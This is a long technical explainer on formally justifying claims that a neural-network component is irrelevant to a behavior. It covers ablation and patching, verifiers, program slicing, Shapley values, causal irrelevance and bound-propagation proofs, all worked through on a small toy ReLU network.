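# When a Model Component Can Soundly Be Declared Irrelevant to a Behavior

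## Components, behaviors and what it means to call a part irrelevant

A trained neural network is a calculation with many parts, and people who work on one often conclude that some part does not matter to a particular behavior. Engineers conclude this when they prune a model, deleting parts of it to save memory or time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations, conclude it whenever they explain a behavior with a few parts and set the rest aside. Both conclusions amount to an irrelevance claim, which is a claim that replacing a component in a stated way, over stated inputs, changes a stated behavior by no more than a stated tolerance.

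A component is any separately replaceable part of a model, such as a neuron, a convolutional filter, an attention head, a layer, or a connection between them. A behavior is a measured property of the output on stated inputs, such as the difference between two logits (the raw scores a language model gives to candidate next words) or whether a chatbot refuses a request. A component that is irrelevant to one behavior may be essential to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common reason, polysemanticity: a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated.

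### A network as a graph

Every network has a computation graph, in which each node computes a value from its inputs and each edge carries a value from one node to the next. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the graph, and this choice determines which irrelevance claims the analyst can state. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) allow a node to be a neuron, a convolution filter or a whole attention head. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

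Transformers, the architecture of current language models, pass information along a residual stream, which consists of a vector for each position in the text. Every component adds its output to the stream, and later components take their input from it. Attention heads move information between positions, while blocks called MLPs transform it at each position separately. Since the stream is a sum, deleting a head removes one term, but it also changes the later terms because the components that produce them receive a different input. The size of a head's own contribution therefore poorly predicts the effect of deleting it.

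A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or a subgraph if the model is treated as a graph, that is proposed to account for a behavior. Anyone who proposes a circuit is also claiming that the remaining components, usually most of the model, are irrelevant to that behavior. In the usual search for a circuit, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher defines the behavior by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and the circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

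The following network is small enough to compute by hand, and later sections use it again. It has two inputs (x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1), five units and one output, y.

```
a = ReLU(x1)
b = ReLU(x1 − a)
c = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9)
d = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2.5)
e = ReLU(a + b − x1 − 0.5)
y = a + b + 10c + d + e
```

Three inputs give these values:

| x1 | x2 | a | b | c | d | e | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
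| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row the two inputs add up to 2, so c is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. The output is a plus ten times c, which is 1 + 1 = 2. Which of the five units count as irrelevant depends on the sense of "irrelevant" being used.

### Ablation, patching and verifiers

Broadly, one can check an irrelevance claim either by replacing the component and observing what happens on some inputs or by proving what must happen on all inputs.

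Ablation means overwriting a component's output with zero, an average, or a value from another input. When the value comes from another input, the method is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output overwritten by its saved Louvre value. If the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component handles information about the landmark.

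If the logits stay the same, the component could still contribute to the answer. Both prompts are English sentences that state where something is, so this experiment would not detect a component that deals only with the language, or only with the fact that the answer is a place. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal the language components but miss the landmark ones. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result supports no claim about behavior outside the prompts it came from. Many errors in irrelevance claims arise because the inputs an experiment samples differ from the inputs the claim covers, its input domain.

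A verifier works on the whole domain at once. It is a program that takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to decide whether any input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second. To check an irrelevance claim, one can give the verifier the intact and altered networks side by side, with the same input to both, and have it check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. If the verifier proves that they cannot, the proof is a certificate that the claim holds on every input in the domain, including infinitely many untested inputs.

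*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. Practical tools aim for soundness and often give up completeness. The scoring of the field's annual contest reflects that priority. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the values a network can reach and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

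Even a sound verifier proves properties of a mathematical model of the network. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so the verdict can depend on the rounding when an output is extremely close to the limit.

### Program slicing

Software engineers asked which parts of a program are relevant long before anyone asked the same of neural networks. A programmer who finds a wrong value on line 200 wants to know which earlier lines could have affected it. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) makes this question precise. The programmer picks a statement and some variables, together called the slicing criterion. A slice is the original program with zero or more statements deleted. It must still run, and on every input on which the original halts, it must also halt and show the same values of those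 variables at that statement. At least one slice always exists, because the whole program qualifies.

*A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) gives the example of a ten-line program that reads a number n and computes the sum and the product of the first n positive integers. Slicing on the product removes the lines that initialize, update and print the sum. The slicer works backward from the criterion, here the product. It keeps any statement that sets a variable used by a kept statement, and any condition that decides whether a kept statement runs.

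This is a static slice. It makes no assumption about the input, so it retains every statement that may affect the chosen value. A dynamic slice retains only the statements that did affect it on a particular run. Tip illustrates the difference with a loop that counts from 1 to n, sets x to 17 when the counter is even and to 18 when it is odd, and prints x at the end. With n = 2, the first pass sets x to 18 and the second overwrites it with 17. The dynamic slice for that run leaves out the assignment of 18, while the static slice is the entire program. With n = 3, the original program prints 18, but the dynamic slice prints 17. The slice was correct for the run with n = 2, but deleting the "irrelevant" line would break the program for every odd n.

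Static slicing is easy to apply to neural networks, but it yields almost no information about them. In the toy network, all five units feed into y, so a slice that follows dependencies keeps all five. Slices of large networks also keep almost everything. In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that almost every neuron affects every output. They built what they describe as the first slicer for deep networks based on data flow.

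Their tool, NNSlicer, therefore measures how much each neuron contributes. It records each neuron's average activation over the training data, runs the samples of interest, and calculates how far each neuron departs from its average. Then it works backward from the output and keeps the neurons and connections with the larger contributions. The slices are small enough to be useful. A slice for a chosen subset of an image classifier's labels could serve as a pruned model with accuracy above 80% and no further training. But the slices are dynamic, meaning that each is computed for a particular set of samples, so they lack the guarantee that made static slices safe to act on.

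### Why exact relevance is hard to compute

One might hope for a cleverer static slicer that drops every statement that makes no difference and retains every statement that does. For programs in general there is no such thing. Weiser showed this with a five-line program:

```
1  read(X)
2  if X then
       (any computation that does not involve X)
3      X := 1
4  else X := 2
5  write(X)
```

Suppose an algorithm could always find the smallest slice for the value of X at line 5. It would keep line 3 if the computation before that line eventually halts, and drop it if the computation runs forever, since line 3 would then never execute. The algorithm could then tell whether an arbitrary computation halts, which is Turing's halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this result to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some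 programs have and others lack.

A tool that must always finish can still be designed to err in only one direction. Weiser's slicer follows dependencies without checking whether they ever make a difference, so its slices are correct but may contain unnecessary statements. Where a program calls outside code that the slicer cannot inspect, it assumes that the code reads and changes every variable within its reach. The result is a sound over-approximation of relevance, meaning a set that contains every relevant part and may contain some irrelevant ones.

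A fixed network is much simpler than an arbitrary program. It has a finite number of units, and a single pass through it always ends, so the halting argument does not apply. For networks with ReLU units, the verification question is decidable, but Isac and colleagues note that it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid make verification harder in theory. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification questions for networks with sigmoid and tanh units is equivalent to an open problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s: whether an algorithm can settle every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. According to *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), such an algorithm is known only if one assumes Schanuel's conjecture,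 an unproved statement in number theory. Attention heads also use the exponential function, in the softmax step that turns scores into weights.

How hard it is to check an irrelevance claim about a transformer depends heavily on which inputs are allowed. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input text at all. An irrelevance claim raises the same kind of question, since it fails exactly when some input makes the two versions of the model differ too much. The satisfiability problem is undecidable if texts can be any length and arithmetic is idealized. It becomes decidable if text length is limited, because only finitely many texts remain, or if arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as it does on real hardware. With fixed-bit arithmetic, however, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with arbitrary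 position embeddings, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

A decidable question can still take too much computation to answer in practice. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has about 1.07 billion numbers from 0 to 1, so even the toy network has about 10^18 possible pairs of inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens. Instead of checking inputs one at a time, verifiers usually save computation by enclosing the output within bounds that are a little too wide, as Hadad and colleagues explain. When the bounds are too wide to settle the matter, the tool returns "unknown", and an analyst who wants a sound result must keep the component. Analysts of networks are therefore in much the same position as analysts of programs, although the obstacle for networks is the amount of computation required rather than impossibility.

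### Two errors

False irrelevance means declaring a component irrelevant when it matters, and false relevance means keeping one that makes no difference. The consequences of each error depend on the purpose. A researcher who keeps too much gets a circuit too large to understand, and an engineer who keeps too much gets a model that is slower than it could be. Someone who deletes a component that matters gets a model that fails on some inputs, perhaps ones that no test contained.

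Static slicers and sound verifiers give an upper bound on the set of relevant components. They start with every component in the set and remove one only when they can prove it irrelevant, so their only possible mistake is to keep an irrelevant component. Any component they remove can be treated as irrelevant within the stated domain and tolerance, but a component may remain only because its irrelevance was too hard to prove.

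Methods that search for important parts ablate or patch components on a sample of inputs and collect the ones that change the behavior. A change beyond the tolerance is solid evidence that a component matters, since it is a counterexample to the claim that the component is irrelevant under that replacement. The absence of a change is only weak evidence of irrelevance, and treating it as a finding leads to false claims of irrelevance. Hadad and colleagues point out that most circuit discovery methods work this way and come without guarantees.

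Testing on more prompts does not always reveal which components matter. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that works as long as either of two others, A or B, supplies the right value. Corrupting either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the value. Testing one component at a time will therefore identify C but miss A and B, however many prompts are used. Both results are accurate for A and B individually, but deleting both components destroys the behavior.

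The two kinds of tool can still work together if they use the same replacement, inputs and tolerance. A component is relevant if the search finds that replacing it changes the behavior by more than the tolerance, and irrelevant if the sound analysis proves that it doesn't. The other components remain undecided, and in a large model that can be nearly all of them.

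## Writing an irrelevance claim precisely enough to test

A testable irrelevance claim specifies a component, a behavior and how to measure it, an input domain, a replacement value, the state of the other components, and a tolerance. Nobody can prove or refute the claim that head 7 does not matter to refusals, because it doesn't specify which prompts count, what replaces the head's output, or how small a change counts as none. A complete claim might read: "On every English prompt of up to 50 tokens, replacing the output of head 7 in layer 12 with its average over a stated dataset, while all other components run as usual, changes the logit of the word 'Sorry' by no more than 0.1."

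In the toy network, changing any one of the six parts of a true claim can make it false. Each row below gives an example. Unless otherwise noted, the tester replaces the unit's output with 0, lets the other units run as usual, measures y on all inputs between 0 and 1, and tolerates a change of 0.01.

| Part | True claim | False claim | Largest change in y in the false case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Unit a is irrelevant | The connection from a to b is irrelevant | 1.5 |
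| Behavior | c is irrelevant to whether y exceeds 0.5 | c is irrelevant to the value of y | 1 |
| Input domain | c is irrelevant if both inputs are at most 0.9 | c is irrelevant if both inputs are at most 1 | 1 |
| Replacement value | a is irrelevant if 0 replaces it | a is irrelevant if its average, 0.5, replaces it | 0.5 |
| Other components | a is irrelevant while b runs | a is irrelevant once b is gone | 1 |
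| Tolerance | c is irrelevant to within 1 | c is irrelevant to within 0.01 | 1 |

In the row on components, cutting one connection does more damage than deleting the whole unit. Unit a sends its value to b, to e and to the output. If the tester cuts only the connection to b, b becomes ReLU(x1 − 0) = x1 while a still contributes x1 to the output, so the output counts x1 twice. Unit e also switches on when x1 exceeds 0.5. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output goes from 1 to 2.5.

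The replacement value matters because b responds to whatever a sends it. If a sends 0, b supplies all of x1 and the output is right. If a always sends 0.5, b supplies only the part of x1 above 0.5, so the output never falls below 0.5, even when x1 is 0.

"All other components intact" is ambiguous. After replacing a, the tester can let the later units recompute their values or hold them at their values from the original run. If b recomputes, it makes up for the loss of a and y stays the same. If b stays at its original value of 0, y falls by x1. Holding the later units fixed measures a's direct contribution to the output, while letting them recompute predicts the effect of deleting a. A claim meant to justify deletion therefore has to specify that the later units recompute.

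The measure of behavior also needs a reference point. A test can compare the altered model's answers with the intact model's to see whether the component affects what the model does, or with the correct answers to see whether it affects accuracy. The two comparisons can give different results, because altering a component can change many answers without making more of them wrong.

### Averages, percentiles and every input

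With all six parts filled in, "no more than the tolerance" can still apply to the average input, to nearly all inputs or to every input. Let f be the intact model, f′ the altered one, m the measure of behavior, and Δ(x) = |m(f′(x)) − m(f(x))| the size of the change on input x. Let D be the input domain, P a probability distribution over D, and ε the tolerance. The three versions are:

```
Mean:         E[Δ(x)] ≤ ε              for x ~ P
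Percentile:   Pr[Δ(x) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ     for x ~ P
Every input:  Δ(x) ≤ ε                 for all x in D
```

With δ = 0.01, the percentile version means that the change stays within the tolerance on at least 99% of inputs.

The every-input version implies the other two, with the same tolerance and for any distribution over D. The mean and percentile versions do not imply it, nor do they imply each other at the same tolerance. A percentile claim does not limit the change on the remaining 1% of inputs, so a few very large changes can push the mean far above ε. If no change can exceed some bound B, the mean is at most ε + δB. By Markov's inequality, a mean change of at most ε implies a weaker percentile claim, that Δ exceeds ε/δ on at most a fraction δ of inputs. For example, a mean change of 0.01 guarantees only that the change is 1 or less on at least 99% of inputs.

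Suppose that all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Unit c is active only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9, a triangle covering 0.5% of the input square. Deleting c changes y by about 0.0017 on average, and the 99th-percentile change is 0. At the corner where x1 and x2 are both 1, the change is 1, half of the correct output. With a tolerance of 0.01, c is therefore irrelevant under the mean and percentile versions but not under the every-input version.

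Engineers who prune a model often report something weaker than any of these, the absolute change in its average score, |E[m(f′(x))] − E[m(f(x))]|. Changes in opposite directions cancel in this average. For example, accuracy stays the same if pruning turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right.

### Removable and strictly irrelevant

The state of the other components matters most to someone who wants to delete several components. A component is removable if replacing it while all others are running keeps the behavior within the tolerance on every input in the domain. In the toy network, a, b, d and e are all removable, since replacing any one of them with 0 leaves y unchanged. Deleting all four leaves only c, and the output on the input (0.5, 0.5) then falls from 0.5 to 0. Adding up the individual effects doesn't bound the combined effect, because deleting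 a or b alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both can change it by up to 1.

Irrelevance can be defined more strictly in terms of the components that are kept. For any subset S of the components, let f_S be the model that keeps S and replaces the rest. S is sufficient if f_S stays within the tolerance of the intact model on every input in the domain, and minimal sufficient if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. A component is strictly irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

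With a tolerance of 0.01, a set of units in the toy network is sufficient exactly when it contains c and at least one of a and b. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {a, c} and {b, c}. Only d and e are in neither set, so only they are strictly irrelevant.

This sufficiency test is monotone, which means that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Whenever that holds, one can remove all the strictly irrelevant components together and stay within the same tolerance. The proof is short:

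1. N is sufficient, because keeping everything changes nothing.
2. Among the sufficient subsets of N, choose one with the fewest components and call it M. No proper subset of M is sufficient, so M is a minimal sufficient set.
3. By definition, M contains no strictly irrelevant component. Removing all such components from N therefore leaves a set that still contains M.
4. By monotonicity, this remaining set is sufficient.

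The same reasoning applies to removing only some of them. It does not apply to components that are merely removable, because each is missing from at least one minimal sufficient set, but not necessarily the same one. For example, either a or b can be removed, because {b, c} and {a, c} are each sufficient, but no sufficient set omits both a and b.

The theorem assumes monotonicity, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when units are added to it. Suppose that three units p, q and r each output the input x, and that the model's output is p + q − r. The intact output is x. Keeping only p gives x, as does keeping only q, so {p} and {q} are the minimal sufficient sets and r is strictly irrelevant. But deleting r alone gives 2x. The theorem fails here because adding q to {p} changes the output to 2x, so the set is no longer sufficient. Whether a circuit in a real network is monotone depends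 on how the analyst replaces everything outside the circuit.

Strict irrelevance is also a demanding standard. If ten identical units do the same job and any one of them is enough, each belongs to a minimal sufficient set, so none is strictly irrelevant, even though any nine could be removed. An engineer can exploit this redundancy by deleting one unit, treating the smaller network as the new model, and testing the remaining units again. In the toy network, a stops being removable once b is gone, and real models contain such backups too.

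### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The strict notion of irrelevance comes from formal explainability, which uses logic to work out why a classifier produced a particular output. It applies to input features rather than internal components. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they vary while the others stay fixed. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

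These definitions apply to networks if "component" replaces "feature" and "keeping" replaces "fixing". An irrelevant feature then corresponds to a strictly irrelevant component. Under a monotone test, a removable component corresponds to a feature that is not necessary, which is a much weaker condition than irrelevance. The proof above also takes its main idea from Huang and Marques-Silva, who show that a sufficient set containing an irrelevant feature must also contain a smaller sufficient set without it.

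Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives an example with the same structure as the toy network. A classifier with three binary features outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 if x1 is 0. On the input (1, 1, 1) it outputs 1, and the abductive explanations are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. Feature x2 is necessary, like unit c, while x1 and x3 can replace each other, like a and b. On the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0, and the only abductive explanation is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant. Because a feature can be relevant on one input and irrelevant on another, an irrelevance claim has to specify its input domain.

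As Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) explain in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so the same features appear in both kinds. In the toy network, the minimal sets whose deletion breaks the behavior are {c} and {a, b}, and the abductive explanations {a, c} and {b, c} each overlap with both. Under a monotone test, one can therefore refute a claim that a component is strictly irrelevant by finding a set of other components that is harmless to delete on its own but breaks the behavior when deleted together with that component. For unit a, {b} is such a set.

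For features, sufficiency is always monotone. A feature that is not fixed may take any value, so fixing more features only shrinks the set of inputs on which the prediction has to hold. Ablation usually substitutes one particular value instead of allowing every value, which is why the theorem does not apply to p, q and r.

### Why a Shapley value does not settle relevance

Practitioners more often rank features by a score. A popular one is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a prediction, let φ(S) be the classifier's average output over all inputs that match the given input on the features in S. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in φ(S) when the feature is added to S, taken over all sets S without it, with every size of S weighted equally.

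One might expect an irrelevant feature to score 0. Huang and Marques-Silva constructed a classifier in which the irrelevant feature gets the largest score of all. It has four binary features and outputs 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 0. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0. As long as x1, x2 and x3 stay at 1, it outputs 0 whatever x4 is, so {x1, x2, x3} is the only abductive explanation and x4 is irrelevant. The Shapley value of x4 depends only on how many of the other three features S contains:

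| Features already fixed | Average output, x4 free | Average output, x4 = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the four differences is 11/64, or about 0.17. The four Shapley values add up to the actual output minus the overall average, which is 0 − 3/16, so x1, x2 and x3 each score about −0.12. The feature that the prediction does not need has the largest score in absolute value.

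The opposite error occurs in a classifier that outputs x1 if x3 is 0 and x2 if x3 is 1. On the input (1, 1, 1), {x2, x3} is an abductive explanation, so x3 is relevant. Fixing x3 lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2 if only x1 is already fixed, raises it from 3/4 to 1 if only x2 is already fixed, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The two effects cancel, so x3 scores 0. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that classifiers with both kinds of error exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features.

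How common the errors are depends on whether one counts functions or inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one on at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature has the top score on at least one input. These errors are rarer when counted by input. The top-score error occurred in 1,664 of about 1.05 million function-input pairs, or 0.16%.

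The errors also occur in a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva found an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one on 151 of the tree's 768 possible inputs. For one patient, the absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) was irrelevant to the result, yet its score was about three times as large as that of vomiting, which was relevant.

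Defenders of Shapley values can object that attribution and relevance may be "different and unrelated measures", a possibility Huang and Marques-Silva discuss. The objection has considerable merit, because x4 in the four-feature classifier does affect the output on other inputs. If x1 is 0 and x2 and x3 are 1, x4 determines the output. The Shapley value averages over such inputs and measures how much learning x4 changes the expected output. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that earlier papers promoted the scores as measures of a feature's influence on the prediction and said that any feature without influence would score 0. They add that an irrelevant feature never appears in a minimal adversarial example, which is a smallest set of feature changes that alters the prediction.

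Other writers judge Shapley values by how people use them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cautions against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts criticisms of SHAP, the best-known tool for estimating Shapley values, mostly as guidance for research, and argues for using imperfect methods. Whichever side is right about explanation in general, neither a Shapley value of 0 nor a large one shows whether a component is irrelevant in the sense needed here.

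The critics no longer want to abandon the idea. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose a new definition of the scores to overcome these flaws, and Marques-Silva's July 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* presented a corrected version called nuSHAP. One way to make a score respect irrelevance is to replace the average φ(S) with the sufficiency test, which gives 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it is not. If the test is monotone, a component then scores 0 exactly when it is strictly irrelevant. In the toy network, c scores 2/3, a and b score 1/6 each, and d and e score 0. Computing these scores requires determining whether each of a great many sets is sufficient.

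### Causal irrelevance

Research on causality has an even stricter notion. David Galles and Judea Pearl axiomatized causal irrelevance in 1997, and Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, extended their system. In Bonet's definition, a variable X is irrelevant to Y given Z if, with Z held at any value, changing X never changes Y, even after someone sets any other variables W to any values. In symbols:

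```
Y(x, z, w; u) = Y(x′, z, w; u)    for every W and all x, x′, z, w, u
```

Here u stands for background conditions that the model takes as given, which for a neural network can be the input. Compared with the six-part claim, this definition allows every possible replacement value and every possible state of the other components, and sets the tolerance to 0.

Only unit d in the toy network meets this standard, if each unit may take any value it can reach when someone sets the other units. Unit d stays at 0 because x1 + x2 can never exceed 2. Unit e is also 0 in the intact network and after any deletions, but setting a to 1 on an input where x1 is 0 raises e to 0.5, and e then contributes to the output. So d is causally irrelevant, d and e are strictly irrelevant, and a, b, d and e are removable.

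Causal irrelevance composes without a separate assumption of monotonicity. Galles and Pearl proved the relevant axiom sound, and Bonet lists it as left intersection. If X is irrelevant to Y with W held fixed, and W is irrelevant to Y with X held fixed, then X and W are jointly irrelevant to Y. This holds because one can change X first and W afterwards, and neither step changes Y. Units a and b don't meet the axiom's conditions, so they are not a counterexample. Changing a changes the output when b is held at 0, and deleting a is harmless only because b can change in response.

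Under another axiom, left decomposition, if a group of variables is jointly irrelevant, so is each of its members. Deletion does not guarantee this. If one unit adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it.

A probabilistic version, restated in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), requires only that changing X leave the probabilities of Y's values the same, with Z held fixed. Like a comparison of average scores, it can miss changes that cancel. Suppose that X is 0 or 1, a fair coin toss is also scored 0 or 1, and Y is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Changing X flips Y every time, yet the probability that Y is 1 remains one half. If the coin instead lands on 1 with probability 0.6, changing X from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that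 Y is 1 from 0.6 to 0.4, so the requirement is not met.

Galles and Pearl excluded such coincidences by assuming stability, which requires every irrelevance in the model to hold under all probability distributions over it. Vashishtha and colleagues report that the axioms for stable models correspond exactly to rules about blocking paths in a directed graph. In a stable model, X is irrelevant to Y given Z when Z blocks every directed path from X to Y. Static slicing uses nearly the same test, so both find almost nothing irrelevant in a densely connected network.

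## Proving that a single component can be removed

To prove that a component is removable, an analyst has to cover every input in the domain. This is easier for ReLU neurons that are always off or always on. If a neuron's input never rises above 0, the neuron always outputs 0, so deleting it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If its input never falls below 0, the neuron passes its input on unchanged, so the analyst can merge it into the surrounding layers. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, call these neurons stably inactive and stably active, respectively. A neuron that switches between the two states may also be removable, but proving it requires comparing the network with an altered copy.

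Analysts usually start with the steps that take the least computation. They first test sampled inputs to refute as many claims as possible, then bound the values that the remaining neurons can take, and use an exact solver only for the claims that are still undecided.

### Refuting the claim with samples

A single counterexample refutes an irrelevance claim. Two inputs are enough to show that a neuron is not stable, if one switches it on and the other switches it off. Running thousands of inputs takes only seconds, so sampling quickly refutes most false claims.

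Sampling can identify neurons that might be removable, but it cannot prove that they are. In the toy network, unit c is active on only 0.5% of the input square, so 100 random inputs have about a 61% chance of missing that region, and 1,000 inputs have about a 0.7% chance. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the region that activates a neuron can be far too small to find by chance.

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, measured how much each step contributes. They studied ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system of 45 small networks, and tested neurons on small regions of the input domain. Bounds proved 68.5% of the neurons stable on average, and 100,000 random inputs per region then showed that another 26.4% switch. That left 5.1% for an exact verifier, which had up to four hours per query and proved a further 1.7% stable. Lahav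 and Katz computed the bounds before they sampled, but the order affects only the computing time.

### Bounding a unit's values

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to bound a neuron. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each network input and works forward, computing a lowest and highest value for every unit. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it takes the upper bound of every term with a positive weight and the lower bound of every term with a negative weight. The toy network gives these results:

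| Unit | Input to the ReLU | Interval bounds | True range | What the intervals prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Always on |
| b | x1 − a | −1 to 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| c | x1 + x2 − 1.9 | −1.9 to 0.1 | −1.9 to 0.1 | Nothing |
| d | x1 + x2 − 2.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Always off |
| e | a + b − x1 − 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 | Nothing |

The upper bound for d is −0.5, so d never switches on and the analyst can delete it. The analyst keeps c because its upper bound is 0.1. This is correct, since c reaches 0.1 when both inputs are 1, and deleting it changes the output for those inputs by 1.

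Unit e never switches on either, but interval propagation doesn't prove it. It gives e an upper bound of 1.5 by combining a = 1 and b = 1 with x1 = 0, which is impossible because a always equals x1. Interval propagation tracks how large each unit can get, but not how the units depend on one another.

Linear bound propagation keeps part of that dependence. It bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of earlier units instead of by fixed numbers. For a stable unit, the linear function is exact. For an unstable ReLU whose input s lies between lb and ub, the output r is at least 0 and at least s, and it lies on or below the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve:

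```
r ≤ ub·(s − lb) / (ub − lb)
```

The analyst substitutes these functions backward until only the network inputs remain, which lets terms that depend on the same input cancel. Unit a is always on, so a = x1. The interval range for b's input is −1 to 1, so b ≤ 0.5(x1 − a) + 0.5 = 0.5. The input to e is then at most x1 + 0.5 − x1 − 0.5 = 0, which is just enough to prove that e never switches on. If the analyst first recomputes b's range with a = x1, b is always 0, and the bound on e's input drops to its true value of −0.5.

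Linear bounds can also fail. Suppose the network had two identical units, p and q, each computing ReLU(x1 − 0.5), and a unit g = ReLU(p − q − 0.1). Since p always equals q, the input to g is always −0.1, and g always outputs 0. The linear bounds are p ≤ 0.5·x1, q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x1 − 0.5. At x1 = 0.5 they allow p to be 0.25 while q is 0, so the upper bound for g's input is 0.15, and the bounds don't prove that g is always 0.

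The same problem arises whenever a verifier compares a network with an altered copy of itself. Most units in the two copies compute nearly the same value, but the verifier bounds each ReLU separately and loosely, and the slack adds up to an apparent difference between the outputs.

### Encoding a ReLU for an exact solver

An exact solver removes the slack by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Many methods write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Serra and colleagues encode a ReLU with input s and output r as follows, apart from the names of the variables:

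```
s = r − t
0 ≤ r ≤ M·z
0 ≤ t ≤ M′·(1 − z)
z is 0 or 1
```

The variable t is the output of an imaginary partner unit that is positive when s is negative. The constants M and M′ are upper bounds on r and t, respectively. The binary variable z indicates whether the ReLU is on. If z = 1, the third line forces t to 0, so r = s, which is possible only if s is not negative. If z = 0, the second line forces r to 0, so t = −s, which is possible only if s is not positive.

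To find out whether a unit is always off, the solver maximizes the unit's input over all network inputs in the domain. It first lets every z take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxed problem gives exactly the linear bound above when M = ub and M′ = −lb. If that bound is too loose to show whether the unit is always off, the solver picks one z, solves the problem separately for z = 0 and z = 1, and keeps splitting until the bounds in every remaining case are tight enough.

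A problem with n undecided ReLUs can have 2^n cases, so deciding one ReLU in advance, using bounds that take little compute, can halve the worst-case work. This is the main reason to compute bounds first. Tight bounds also give smaller values for M and M′, which make the relaxed problem more accurate.

For unit e, only b has an undecided z. In both cases the input to b, x1 − a, is 0, so b is 0 and the input to e is −0.5. The exact solver also settles unit g. When p and q are both on or both off, p − q is 0. One can be on while the other is off only at x1 = 0.5, where both output 0. So p − q is always 0, and the largest possible input to g is −0.1.

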